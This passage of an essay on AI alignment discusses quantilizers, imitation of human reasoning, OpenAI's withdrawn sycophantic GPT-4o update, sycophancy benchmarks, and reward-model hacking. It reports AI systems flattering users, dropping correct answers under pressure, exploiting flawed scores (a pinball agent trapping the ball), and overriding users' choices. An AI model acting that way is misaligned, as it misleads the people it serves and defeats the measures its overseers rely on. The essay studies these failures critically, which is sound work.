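| Everything (pure imitation) | 0.31 |
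| Top 50% | 0.62 |
| Top 20% | 0.79 |
| Top 10% | 0.69 |
| Top 1% | 0.25 |
| Only the highest score | 0.10 |

Keeping 20 per cent works best here, but a designer who didn't know the true values couldn't have worked that out.

A quantilizer that keeps the top 10 per cent is guaranteed not to make any action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the expected harm that the score overlooks is 1 under the base distribution, it is at most 10 under the quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The picker will probably be fine, even without inspecting any apples. A quantilizer is also unlikely to hand its job to a program that maximises the score, if that would be a strange thing for a person to do.

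Quantilizing reduces performance. If only one plan in a million would solve a hard problem, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 per cent will choose such a plan at most one time in ten thousand. Everitt and colleagues accept that an AI that quantilizes may earn much less of the reward it can observe, but they think it will often earn more of the true reward.

Repeating the choice weakens the guarantee. Suppose a person takes a certain odd step one time in ten, and the score ranks that step highest. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10 per cent then takes it every time. A person would take the odd step ten times in a row only once in ten billion attempts, while the quantilizer would always do so. The quantilizer would have to choose among whole ten-step plans to stay within the tenfold limit.

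Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on how the score is wrong. It holds if the score can underrate an action by only a limited amount. If the score can leave out unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games. In one, a hopping robot that maximised how far it leaned forward fell over. In another, a pinball player that maximised its score trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce for ever. The quantilizers did better than the maximising programs in all three games. Compared with programs that copied human players, they did clearly better only with the hopping robot, when they kept the top 1 per cent. They did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game for which the theory gave any guarantee. Carey notes that the trained programs only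 approximated a true quantilizer, which may explain some of these results. His results are good evidence against maximising a bad score, but they don't show that quantilising is generally better than copying people.

Steiner's verdict holds up well. A quantilizer rarely takes bizarre actions, such as putting the sedative in the tea, but it doesn't protect against bad actions that are common, such as answer A. Locking a cupboard and opening it are both ordinary, so the smoker's assistant would choose between them by its score, and her observers disagree about that score.

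### Imitating people

Steiner is more hopeful about an AI that reasons as people do, only faster and for longer. He admits that nobody knows how to build one, and he worries that designers will have to choose between human-like reasoning and high performance. A system made of thousands of human-like parts may not share the values of any of them, just as a company can do something that none of its employees would do alone.

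Steiner argues that there are no true human values, in reply to the objection that this approach puts them inside the AI. The designers still have to decide what counts as "better" human reasoning, and they need people's meta-preferences to do that.

A reader suggested that we already trust our own future preferences in strange situations, because we have no alternative, and could trust a good imitation of us for the same reason. Steiner wouldn't trust his own judgement of a situation that someone had chosen because it made his judgements strange. He would want the AI to consider such a situation and decide not to enter it. An imitator would have to copy that reluctance too.

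Imitation also requires choosing whom to imitate. A copy of the smoker would open the cupboard in the evening and regret it in the morning, and a copy of one of her friends would take that friend's side.

### The GPT-4o update

Companies build today's chatbots with a mixture of these approaches. A model first learns to predict text. It then learns to imitate example answers, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*. Further training rewards answers that people or other programs rate highly, often using the Bradley-Terry formula. Some of the ratings are based on written principles.

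In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI had reasons to think this would be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the thumbs data had likely contributed, but it didn't publish an experiment that isolated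 the data's effect.

OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None was part of the release process |

OpenAI trusted the trial users over the testers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

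Both kinds of mistake contributed. OpenAI mispredicted how several changes that had each looked beneficial would work together. It also mistook users' approval for value, both when it trained the model on their ratings and when it tested the model on a small group of users, partly by how they rated it. A model that has learned to please people will tend to pass a test of whether people are pleased, and only the testers were judging anything other than that.

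OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which is the same problem as the smoker's thumbs-up button. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help if people judge better when they are further from the moment of choice. It also favours the smoker's morning self, and economists disagree about whether that is right.

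Asking Steiner's questions would have revealed some of these problems in advance. OpenAI would have had to admit, on the range of values, that a button with two positions records very little of what people care about. OpenAI itself said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. It had a better answer on meta-preferences, because users could already write custom instructions about how the model should behave, although someone who enjoys flattery has little reason to write an instruction against it.

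### Measuring sycophancy

The usual explanation for why models flatter users is that people rate flattering answers highly and models learn to give them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. It measured how often each copy dropped a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, or protected a user's self-image.

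Most of the sycophancy appeared before the models were trained on preferences. On the opinion test, where 50 per cent would be neutral, models trained only to predict text agreed with the user about 72 per cent of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, they agreed between 80 and 92 per cent of the time. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

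Human ratings may still be part of the cause despite these results. In all three models' preference data, the answers that raters or other judges chose were more sycophantic on average, by the researchers' internal measure, than the ones they rejected. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had learned from preferences, so the flattery may have come indirectly from ratings. Nobody has traced a model of GPT-4o's size in this way. Still, OpenAI's account fits the finding reasonably well, since a reward signal can hold sycophancy in check only if the model already tends somewhat towards it.

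More important for an assessor, the model Tülu 3's average score on the test of whether a model protects the user's self-image rose from 47.5 to 74.5 per cent when it learned to copy example answers. This doesn't refute Steiner, because copying answers is much cruder than copying human reasoning, but it does show that an imitator's values depend on which examples its designers choose. Those examples needn't resemble ordinary human behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study of interpersonal advice by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI systems validate what users have done more often than people do, even when it was unsafe or unethical.

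Newer and larger models still have the problem. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models talk for ten turns with a simulated user who kept pushing for agreement. Failure rates ranged from 26.2 per cent of conversations (Grok 4.6) to 64.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position because the user insisted. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy and favoured ones in which another model had already failed, so the figures don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. But 94 per cent of the failures came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

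Other tests give different numbers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which models changed their answer 46 per cent of the time when asked only "are you sure?". It also cites evidence that a model's measured sycophancy changes substantially if the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), researchers define sycophancy differently and rarely ask people whether an answer seems sycophantic to them. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model interprets people well.

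### When the score itself goes wrong

The *reward model* that companies fit to people's ratings adds its own error. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which optimising the observed reward reliably raised it, but the models' performance on a hidden measure of safety did not improve and sometimes got worse.

A common way to use a reward model is to draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score. In the quantilizer example, which has five possible answers, drawing eight times raises the average true value from 0.31 to 0.68. Drawing a hundred times lowers it to 0.29, and drawing a thousand times lowers it to 0.10, because answer E is then almost certain to be drawn and have the highest score.

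*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from each answer's score when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers. The penalty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. In the example, a large enough penalty on D and E would leave C with the highest score.

A penalty on unusual answers is a good answer to the question about unfamiliar situations, but it wouldn't have stopped GPT-4o from flattering people. Yang and colleagues found that flattery is common in what models already write, so the penalty barely reduces it. Steiner's warning about limits on large effects applies here too, because a system can behave badly in familiar situations.

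### What written principles settle

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update came out. This principle didn't prevent the update from being sycophantic, but by that standard the update was a failure, even though users in the trial had liked the new model. A company that judged its models only by user approval would have had no grounds for withdrawing the update until approval fell. In Armstrong's terms, the principle is a normative assumption that people's liking an answer doesn't make it good.

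The Model Spec's principle against sycophancy left open what counts as sycophancy in a particular conversation. OpenAI said it taught its models to apply the Model Spec partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. These ratings therefore helped determine how models interpreted a principle that was supposed to limit the influence of approval. OpenAI concluded that it also needed strong tests of whether models meet its stated goals.

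Pulipaka and colleagues measured what a written instruction can do. They told the models to put accuracy first, and in a separate experiment gave some of them longer instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth. They also counted cold replies, which ignored or distorted what users had said about their feelings or overrode their choices:

| | No special instruction | Accuracy first | Accuracy and warmth |
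|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | 5.5% | 41.8% | Under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, cold | 0.9% | 15.5% | Under 2% |

Written instructions can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but a model that follows one value closely may neglect another that nobody wrote down. The researchers adjusted the longer instructions by hand to score well on their own test, so the last column shows what is possible, not what to expect elsewhere. They also warn developers against using their automatic judge as a reward. A model trained that way would learn to satisfy one program's interpretation of the rules.

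People who agree on a principle can still apply it differently. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of nurses and doctors, who share principles such as autonomy and justice, but nurses may concentrate on speaking up for the patient and doctors on getting the diagnosis right. Li also describes a study of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States, which found differences between the rules participants discussed and those AI developers had written. An assessor should therefore check who wrote the principles and who was left out, as well as the content of the principles.

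Pulipaka and colleagues use two reasonable rules that don't settle the smoker's case. The first is that a model should keep a well-supported position when a user merely insists or is upset. The second is that it should leave personal decisions to the user. At nine in the evening the smoker asks for the key, and her only new reason is that she has had a terrible day. If the assistant treats keeping the cupboard locked as its own well-supported position, it should keep the key. If it treats smoking as her personal decision, it should hand the key over, but she also made a personal decision that morning when she asked it not to give her the key. The assistant's designers have to choose between these readings, and they should tell her which one they chose before she gives it the key.
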